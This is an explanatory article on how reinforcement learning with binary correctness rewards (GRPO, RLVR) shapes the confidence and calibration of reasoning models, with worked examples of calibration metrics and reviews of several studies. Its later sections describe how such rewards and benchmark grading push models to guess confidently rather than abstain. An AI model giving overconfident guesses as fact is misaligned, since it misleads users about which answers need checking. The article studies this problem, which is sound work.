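# How reinforcement learning for correct answers affects the confidence of reasoning models and agents

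## How reasoning models are trained and how their confidence is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before answering. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for instance by running code or searching the web. Developers train both largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and an update makes successful attempts more likely. The usual score, called a binary correctness reward, is 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

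A reward for correct answers alone does not depend on how confident the model was, but users need to know its confidence to decide which answers to check. The question is whether training with this reward leaves models overconfident. Studies of this question measure different things at different stages of training, so this section begins with the stages and the measures.

### The stages of training

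Pretraining takes most of the computing time. The model processes trillions of tokens of text, and at each position its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The product is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers apply the same loss to example outputs, such as worked solutions to questions.

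Preference feedback consists of judgments about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judgments, without a reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the output.

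The Olmo 3 model family from the Allen Institute for AI is a complete and public example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and turned it into a reasoning model by SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. For the 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining and its follow-up phases took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about 9. The RLVR stage used roughly 105,000 prompts. Its maths checker returns 1 if the answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and its instruction-following checker returns 1 only if the response meets every constraint. For general chat, a second language model grades the response anywhere between 0 and 1, so a stage called RLVR can include rewards that aren't binary.

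Not every developer follows this order. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition maths exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The better-known R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, more SFT, and a second round of reinforcement learning whose last 400 steps added rewards from preference models. The confidence of a released model like R1 reflects all of these stages, so to isolate the effect of one, researchers have to compare the model just before it with the model just after.

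### One GRPO step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm. The older method, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict how well each attempt should score. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of several attempts at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16.

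Take the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", whose answer is 24. The model writes eight full solutions. Three end in 24, two in 18, one in 20, one in 22, and one in "I don't know". The checker gives the first three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. GRPO then converts each reward r into an advantage, which is its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

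$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.29, and each incorrect one gets −0.77. These values use the definition in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which calculates the variance by dividing by G, the number of answers. Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead, which gives +1.21 and −0.72, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.

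Every token of a solution receives the advantage of the whole solution, so a false start inside a correct solution gets +1.29 and a sound step inside a wrong one gets −0.77. The objective multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Increasing this product raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Clipping stops the objective from rewarding movement of the ratio outside a narrow band, typically about 20% either side of its starting value, according to the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026). Many versions also add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

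After the step, the three solutions that ended in 24 are slightly more likely and the other five are slightly less likely. "I don't know" gets the same −0.77 as the wrong numbers, so guessing is the better strategy under this reward. If the checker extracts only the number, "24, though I am not sure" gets the same reward as "24".

The size of each advantage depends on how many solutions in the group are correct. If seven out of eight are correct, each correct solution gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. They also don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so inflates the advantages on questions that are very easy or very hard for the model.

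### Three readings of confidence

Suppose a model is asked "Which city is the capital of Australia?" with the options A (Sydney), B (Canberra), C (Melbourne) and D (Perth). When it must write a letter, it gives B a probability of 0.74, A 0.20, C 0.04 and D 0.02. It writes B, so its token-probability confidence is 74%. When asked to add a percentage, it writes "95%", which is its stated confidence. The prompt also allows "I don't know", and the model's choice to answer without hedging is its behavioural confidence.

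The model's construction doesn't force these readings to agree. The model writes the "95%" because training made those tokens likely at that point in the text. Behaviour on a single question gives a yes or a no rather than a probability, but over many questions researchers can compare how often a model answers, or declares a task finished, with how often it is right.

Confidence is harder to measure from token probabilities when the answer is free text than when it is a single letter. Ma and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the output tokens. That product shrinks as the text gets longer, and the probability of a single answer is split among phrasings such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoid these problems by sampling 50 responses, grouping them by meaning and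 using the largest group's share as the confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

For reasoning models, researchers must also choose whether to measure confidence in an answer given the reasoning already written. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) does so, defining confidence as the probability of the final answer token given everything before it. In the divisor example, a solution that has just reached 18 may give the token "18" a probability of about 99%, although only two of the eight solutions (25%) reached 18. Both measures of confidence rest on token probabilities. Results for reasoning models are hard to compare unless the studies made the same choice.

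### Calibration and its measures

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give an example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. More generally, predictions made with confidence p should be correct with probability p, for every p. A model is overconfident if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy on the same questions.

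Consider ten answers. Five have a confidence of 90%, and four of those are right. Five have a confidence of 60%, and two of those are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the n answers into groups B₁ to B_M by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The gaps are 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

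The Brier score skips the grouping. It takes the squared distance between each confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the 90% group, the four right answers add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. In the 60% group, the two right answers add 0.16 each and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing it by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225.

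AUROC takes every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counts how often the right one had the higher confidence, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}\,n_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

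Changing the confidences affects the measures differently. The table compares these ten answers with three other cases, two of which keep the same six right answers and change only the confidences.

| Ten answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five at 90% (4 right), five at 60% (2 right) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| All at 100% (6 right) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.50 |
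| All at 60% (6 right) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Five at 90% (4 right), five at 60% (4 right) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.185 | 0.50 |

A model that always gives 100% confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Its ECE equals its error rate, because all its answers fall in one group and the gap is 1 minus the accuracy. A model that always gives 60% has a perfect ECE but is no more useful for finding errors. Its Brier score is worse than the first model's because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, the Brier score combines calibration with refinement, which is how well the confidences separate good answers from bad.

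In the last row the ECE is again 0.15, but most of it comes from underconfidence, because the 60% group is right 80% of the time. To separate overconfidence from underconfidence, Ma and colleagues report a positive calibration error (PCE), which sums the same weighted gaps only over groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. The PCE is 0.15 in the first row and 0.05 in the last. The last row also shows that ECE depends on how answers are grouped. If all ten answers are pooled into one group, the two errors partly cancel and the ECE falls to 0.05.

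If every group is overconfident, the absolute value in the formula can go, and the weighted sums collapse into two averages:

$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

The first row fits this identity, since 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. The identity matters for reading studies of RLVR because that training raises accuracy. A model that always states 100% confidence and goes from 60% to 80% correct halves its ECE without any change in its confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7% and ECE fell from 29.9 to 24.4 points. If every group was overconfident, which is likely given that most confidences were near 100%, then mean confidence rose slightly, from about 97.4% to 98.1%, even though ECE improved.

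Ma and colleagues introduced PCE partly because ECE can fall in this trivial way. But PCE still has this problem when every group is overconfident, because it then equals ECE and both fall as accuracy rises. Mean confidence and accuracy, reported side by side, are the safest evidence of how training changed confidence.

### Why likelihood training favours calibration

The loss in pretraining and SFT, cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the model reports the true probability. Suppose a token follows a certain kind of context with frequency q, and the model gives it probability p. The expected loss is

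$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and its derivative is zero exactly at p = q. Both higher and lower values of p cost something on average.

Nakkiran and colleagues give an intuition for why training should match a model's confidence in whole answers to its accuracy. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss (from 0.696 to 0.673 in the two-outcome formula above). Long training should make such an easy improvement.

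That last step needs an argument, since real networks never reach the best possible loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimizing a proper loss can leave even logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, badly miscalibrated. It proves that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss by much. Nakkiran and colleagues extend this result to language models, but they have to assume that pretraining leaves no easy adjustments that would lower the loss by much, and that the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing.

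Their experiments support this. Across more than 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. Base models that reasoned step by step on maths were underconfident. Their most frequent answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

All of this holds only relative to the training distribution. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the text, so if three in ten relevant passages name Sydney as Australia's capital, the best probability for Sydney is 30%, even though the capital is Canberra. Xie and colleagues therefore limit their claim about SFT to training data that represent the real task. Repeated training on a small dataset can also harm calibration. Guo and colleagues found that an image classifier's test error fell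 from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the same test images got worse. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large language models mostly avoid this because their datasets are so big that training loss and test loss are nearly equal. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines another problem, which affects long outputs. In training the model adds one token to genuine text, but in use it continues its own output, and errors accumulate.

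Training with RLVR or preference feedback does not maximize the likelihood of a dataset, so the argument does not apply to it. Nakkiran and colleagues see no reason to expect calibration after such training, though their theory does not rule it out.

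## What happens to confidence during training for correct answers

On tasks like those in the training set, reinforcement learning for correct answers usually raises a model's confidence a little, or leaves it unchanged if it was already near 100%. Accuracy usually rises more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy tends to narrow, though it stays large. The evidence comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and one measure of overconfidence can rise while another falls in the same training run.

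### A run in which token probabilities rose

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of roughly 40,000 maths questions. They switched off the model's long reasoning mode, sampled eight solutions per question and trained for about 120 steps. During training, the model's mean confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so almost every solution ended up with nearly the same high confidence. PCE, which counts only overconfident groups, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They use the run to motivate DCPO, a method that trains stated confidence with a separate reward.

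They don't say which measure of confidence these curves use, but the PCE values suggest token probabilities. The same two values appear in their main results as the token-probability averages over five maths benchmarks, while the PCE averages for stated confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The PCE curve also seems to cover all five benchmarks, because the token-probability values for AIME 2024 alone are different, rising from 0.431 to 0.505.

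The formula they print, a plain product of token probabilities, can't have produced a mean of 0.88. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, each token would need a probability of about 0.9999. They cite *C²GSPG* (2025) for the measure, and the definition there corrects for length:

$$c = \pi(o \mid q)^{1/|o|} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Here o is the solution, |o| its length in tokens and q the question. The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If Ma and colleagues used this version, a confidence of 0.98 means that the typical token was easy to predict, not that the model gave its answer a 98% chance of being right. A 1,000-token solution with this confidence has a total probability of about two in a billion. Most tokens in a fluent solution are predictable whether or not the answer is correct, so the rise to 0.98 is good evidence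 that the model's output became more concentrated, but weaker evidence about calibration.

The published calibration figures are also inconsistent. PCE adds up some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, yet the trained model has a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. The confidence curve conflicts with the reported ECE too. Mean confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE, which for token probabilities on AIME 2024 limits it to 74% before training and 80% after, well below the curve's 98%. The direction of the curve is believable, but the rise in PCE is weak evidence.

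### Runs that began near 100%

Yaldiz and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on three sizes of Qwen3. They trained each model on 500 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and, separately, on 500 prompts from OpenAI Moderation, which the model had to label safe or unsafe. They tested the models on the remaining data and on two datasets not used in training, OpenBookQA and XSTest. They measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token.

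The table gives their CommonsenseQA results in percent. The last column is the ceiling on mean confidence, computed before rounding.

| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B, start | 67.5 | 29.9 | 97.4 |
| 1.7B, SFT | 68.6 | 7.4 | 75.9 |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 73.7 | 24.4 | 98.1 |
| 4B, start | 77.0 | 21.0 | 97.9 |
| 4B, SFT | 79.1 | 8.8 | 87.9 |
| 4B, GRPO | 81.8 | 17.0 | 98.8 |
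| 8B, start | 80.5 | 16.8 | 97.3 |
| 8B, SFT | 81.3 | 6.0 | 87.3 |
| 8B, GRPO | 83.8 | 14.8 | 98.6 |

The starting models and the GRPO models gave most answers a confidence close to 1, so the last column should be close to their actual mean confidence. Its values stayed between 97% and 99% at every model size, and ECE fell because accuracy rose. Yaldiz and colleagues interpret their results the same way, and their confidence histograms look almost the same before and after GRPO.

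The other datasets show the same pattern. GRPO lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test set, but in eleven of them ECE fell by less than accuracy rose. On the two moderation datasets, the 1.7B model's accuracy and ECE add up to 100.0% after GRPO, compared with about 98% before. A model that gives every answer a confidence of practically 100% would produce this sum.

SFT, by contrast, cut the smallest model's mean confidence on CommonsenseQA from about 97% to no more than 76%. It gave a lower ECE than GRPO in all twelve combinations, but GRPO was more accurate in eleven of them.

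The whole difference in calibration can't be credited to the training objective, because the SFT models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first. An answer token is much easier to predict once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, which is how Yaldiz and colleagues explain the GRPO models' high confidence. They didn't test SFT on worked reasoning or GRPO on immediate answers, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of reasoning first. They also picked the best checkpoint of each run on the test set, which probably makes both methods look better than they are.

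Stated confidence can already be high before training for correct answers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B and two other small models to state a confidence between 0 and 1 on DeepScaleR questions. Before any further training, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also clustered at the high values. They then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, rewarding only correctness. On 2,000 held-out questions from the same dataset, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.2% and ECE fell from 33.9 to 26.3 points. The upper limit on mean stated confidence, which is accuracy plus ECE, rose only from 94.9% to 96.5%.

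### Raising overconfidence and failing to remove it

The claim that "RLVR makes models overconfident" can mean either that training widens the gap between confidence and accuracy or that it leaves an existing gap in place. The next table compares the runs, with values in percent.

| Run and reading of confidence | Accuracy | Ceiling on mean confidence | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues, token probabilities, five maths benchmarks | 49.0 → 60.4 | 80.1 → 85.2 | 31.1 → 24.8 |
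| Ma and colleagues, stated confidence, same benchmarks | 46.4 → 57.4 | 89.9 → 94.6 | 43.5 → 37.2 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, stated confidence, eight maths benchmarks | 59.3 → 64.2 | 93.7 → 95.7 | 34.4 → 31.5 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, answer token, CommonsenseQA, 1.7B | 67.5 → 73.7 | 97.4 → 98.1 | 29.9 → 24.4 |

In every row, the ceiling on confidence rose and ECE fell. Even the steep confidence curve from Ma and colleagues fits this pattern. Confidence rose by about 10 points, but accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 15 points, from 27.5% to 42.5%, so overconfidence, measured as mean confidence minus accuracy, shrank in that run too.

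The GRPO model is usually less overconfident on this kind of task than it was before training, because it is right more often. It is still far more overconfident than a model trained by SFT on the same questions.

For someone deciding which answers to check, the wrong answers matter most. Training made these rarer but no easier to spot, so the fall in ECE overstates the improvement. After GRPO, the 1.7B model had a mean confidence of about 98.1%, and 26.3% of its answers were wrong. Even if every right answer had a confidence of 100%, the wrong ones would have to average at least 92%.

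High starting confidence also makes it hard to see whether training raises confidence. A model that starts at 97% can gain at most 3 points, so the CommonsenseQA runs don't show whether the training method leaves confidence unchanged or would raise it from a lower starting point. The moderation results hint that training may raise confidence, since the 1.7B model's confidence rose nearly as far as it could. In the run by Ma and colleagues, confidence started lower and rose further, which also suggests that training raises it, although they measured confidence differently.

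Confidence doesn't always rise, however. Ma and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, and tested each on the same five maths benchmarks. ECE fell in nine of the ten cases. The ceiling on mean confidence fell in four, including a drop from 75% to 61% for Llama on AMC 2024. Some of these tests are small (AIME has 30 questions a year), so a single drop could be noise, but the results don't support a general rule that confidence goes up.

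### Starting from a pretrained model

All the models so far had been through post-training before these experiments began. Ma and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues use "base" to mean a released Qwen3 model that already follows instructions, not one fresh from pretraining. Its high confidence may come from any of the earlier training stages. The experiments therefore measure the effect of additional RLVR and can't show what RLVR does to a model that starts out calibrated. Yaldiz and colleagues expect such a model to become overconfident too, because each rewarded solution makes its own answer token more likely, but they leave the experiment to future work.

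Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, come closer to that experiment. They ran GRPO on two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, using 20,000 questions from DeepScaleR. They measured confidence by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-corrected confidence above, so low perplexity means high confidence. They calculated AUROC for each test question from several sampled solutions, then averaged the results across questions.

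This score fell steadily during training while accuracy rose. On AIME 2025, the trained 7B model scored 0.54, barely above chance. In the divisor example, three right and five wrong solutions make 15 pairs, so a score of 0.54 would mean the right solution had the higher confidence in about eight. The score also fell under GSPO, a relative of GRPO that updates on whole solutions instead of single tokens. Wang, Lou and colleagues attribute the drop to right and wrong solutions both becoming more predictable, which erased the difference between them.

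Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether this loss is general. In the Qwen3-8B run by Ma and colleagues, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 for token probabilities and from 0.61 to 0.53 for stated confidence. But when they trained the same model on programming problems, AUROC rose on all three code benchmarks, including a rise from 0.66 to 0.79 on one. Wang, Luo and colleagues found a slight rise for stated confidence on maths, from 0.72 to 0.73. These AUROC figures pool different questions, so a model can score well just by being more confident on easy ones. The comparison within a single question is a harder test because it removes this advantage.

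Wang, Lou and colleagues found that a base model trained with RLVR gets worse at distinguishing its right solutions from its wrong ones. This can happen whether or not the gap between confidence and accuracy grows, so the experiment still doesn't settle whether RLVR creates overconfidence from scratch. They chose not to compare average confidence with accuracy, because perplexity isn't an estimate of the chance of being right.

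## Why a reward for correctness alone makes guessing pay

A common explanation for the overconfidence of RLVR models is that a binary correctness reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this kind of reward encourages overconfident guessing. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that the trained model can be expected to be overconfident because the reward is an accuracy objective rather than a proper scoring rule.

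This explanation doesn't distinguish between three choices: whether the model answers or abstains (its behavioural confidence), whether it states high or low confidence (its stated confidence), and whether it spreads its probability over several answers or puts it all on one (its token-probability confidence). The reward favours answering and concentrating probability, but it doesn't favour any stated confidence over another.

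### Answering or abstaining

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If the model's best guess has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for answering is p, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above 0. A blind guess among four options has an expected reward of 0.25. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random guess has an expected reward of 1/365, or about 0.003, which is still more than the reward for saying "I don't know".

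Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a grader gives every response 1 or 0 and always gives abstentions 0. If the list of possible answers is finite and at least one is correct, then whatever the model's beliefs, some answer has a positive chance of earning 1 and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining. The result doesn't cover questions where the answer key counts "I don't know" as correct, as it does for many questions in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias.

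Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t):

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20, so it should answer. With a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20, so it should abstain. The table gives the expected score for answering at four thresholds.

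| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 60% chance of being right | 80% chance | 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, has the correct value of 3. It also points out that a grader can get the same decisions without a penalty by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error.

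A penalty for wrong answers works as intended only if the model accurately estimates its chance of being correct. A model that estimates 80% when the true chance is 60% will answer at the 0.75 threshold and lose 0.60 points per question on average.

Under GRPO, the pressure to guess also varies across questions, because "I don't know" gets a negative advantage only if another attempt at the same question succeeds. Even if the model guesses in all 16 attempts at the birthday question, the chance that at least one is right is about 4%. Otherwise, all 16 fail and the model learns nothing from them. In a group with exactly one correct guess, that guess gets an advantage of +3.87 and every other response, including any "I don't know", gets −0.26. Most of the pressure against abstaining therefore comes from questions that the model sometimes gets right. This calculation can't predict whether a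 habit of guessing then spreads to questions the model has almost no chance of getting right, because that depends on how the model generalizes.

### The stated number

Suppose the model adds "95%" to its answer and the checker grades only the answer. The expected reward is then p, the probability that the answer is correct, whatever confidence the model states. But under the Brier score, a model with a 60% chance of being right does worse on average by (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 if it states 90% than if it states 60%.

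Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence c. A correct answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), so the expected reward is

$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

In their definition, a reward has an overconfidence bias if overstating p by any amount always lowers the expected reward less than understating it by the same amount. With the binary correctness reward, f is always 1 and g is always 0, so neither mistake lowers the expected reward and there is no bias in either direction. They classify this reward as weakly proper because stating the true probability earns as much as stating any other number. Damani and colleagues likewise define a proper scoring rule as one under which no other report does better than the truth, and a score that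 stays constant whatever the report meets that definition. The binary reward is therefore proper for stated confidence, but not strictly proper, because the truth is not the only best report.

A reward would actually encourage exaggeration if a model that stated confidence c gained c for a correct answer and lost c for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward is c(2p − 1), which is highest at c = 100% whenever p is above one half. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.12 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%.

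The binary reward doesn't encourage models to exaggerate their confidence, but it can't correct those that already do. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with a range of rewards and had them state a confidence with each answer. Models trained with the correctness-only reward were generally the most overconfident, while a reward that included the Brier score left Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct well calibrated on maths. They put the correctness-only reward at the overconfident end of their range because it is the limit of a family of rewards biased towards overconfidence. But in that limit, the penalty for misstating confidence shrinks to zero, and the bias disappears with it. Their results therefore show only that this reward fails to remove overconfidence.

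Stated confidence sometimes rises, though. Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a correctness-only reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. Mean stated confidence can't have been above about 93% before training, because it can't exceed the sum of accuracy and ECE. Afterwards it must have been practically 100%, since the Brier score and the ECE both equalled the error rate of 0.37. The researchers asked the model to state its confidence only when testing it, so the reward can't have acted on those numbers directly. The rise must be a side effect of other changes in the model.

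Even when a model states its confidence as a number during training, it gets no systematic push towards high numbers, provided that the number comes after the answer. In the divisor example, suppose that some of the solutions ending in 24 add "80%" and others add "95%". They all get the same advantage. Training on each solution makes its number more likely and the others less likely, but the model writes each number in proportion to its current probability, so before clipping these pushes cancel out on average. The stated numbers can still drift randomly, and training the same network on everything else in the solution can affect them indirectly.

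A model can state its confidence accurately and still guess. Kalai and colleagues imagine a model that gives a wrong answer to every question and states 0% confidence each time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. A reward that made stated confidence accurate would therefore not necessarily stop the guessing.

### The distribution over answers

Suppose the model's evidence gives three possible answers chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being correct. If the model writes them with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃, its expected reward is

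$$0.5\,\pi_1 + 0.3\,\pi_2 + 0.2\,\pi_3$$

If three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being correct, a model that samples them in those proportions gets an expected reward of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that always gives the first answer gets 0.5. Expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so moving 0.1 of probability from the second answer to the first adds 0.02 regardless of how much the first already has. The best policy therefore puts all the probability on the first answer. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the answers' chances of being correct, and it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that can be correct.

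The model that samples in proportion is calibrated, because its average confidence and its accuracy are both 38%. The model that always gives the first answer has 100% confidence and 50% accuracy. The reward has raised accuracy by 12 points and created 50 points of overconfidence, so it does push token probabilities towards overconfidence. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model for choosing among fixed options, also concludes that a 1-or-0 reward trains the answer and not its probability. Abstaining counts in the formula as a fourth answer worth 0, so the best policy never abstains either.

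Losing the alternative answers can matter as much as the inflated confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a model assigns probabilities of 0.40 to tuberculosis, 0.30 to pneumonia and 0.30 to bronchitis. If those figures are right, the model gets an average reward of 0.34 by sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities and 0.40 by always naming tuberculosis. A model that had fully learned to always name tuberculosis would be wrong in 60% of such cases and would never mention pneumonia or bronchitis, however many times a doctor asked.

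The checker for a maths question accepts the same answer every time, so if a model practised one question for long enough, the best policy would be to put all its probability on the correct answer, and its certainty would be justified. A chance of 0.5 in these examples makes sense for a set of questions that the model can't tell apart, where the first answer is correct in half of them. Damani and colleagues similarly point out that an answer, once given, is either right or wrong, but a model with limited information can still be uncertain about which. Concentrating probability on one answer should therefore damage calibration most on questions whose answers the model can't work out or hasn't learned. The calculation gives only the best policy, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

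### The argument about benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues use the guess-or-abstain calculation in a wider argument about why language models still give confident false answers, or hallucinations, after years of work to prevent them. It has five premises:

1. Pretraining leads to some false answers even if the training text contains no errors.
2. A model could avoid giving these false answers by abstaining.
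3. Most influential benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.
4. On such benchmarks, a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains.
5. Developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by their benchmark scores.

It follows that development favours models that guess.

The first premise rests on a theorem. A model that generates text can also be used to classify statements as valid or erroneous, and the rate at which it generates errors is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, no classifier can do well on those it has rarely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should give false answers for at least about 20% of birthdays. The bound assumes that the model is calibrated in a weak sense, which the authors expect of pretraining but not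 of later stages. They prove the second premise with the example of a program that answers only what it can find in a question-and-answer database or compute with a calculator. It never hallucinates because it outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

To support the third claim, they examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine grade responses as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

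Two OpenAI models show how the grading favours guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, Kalai and colleagues got these results:

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, standard prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, standard prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

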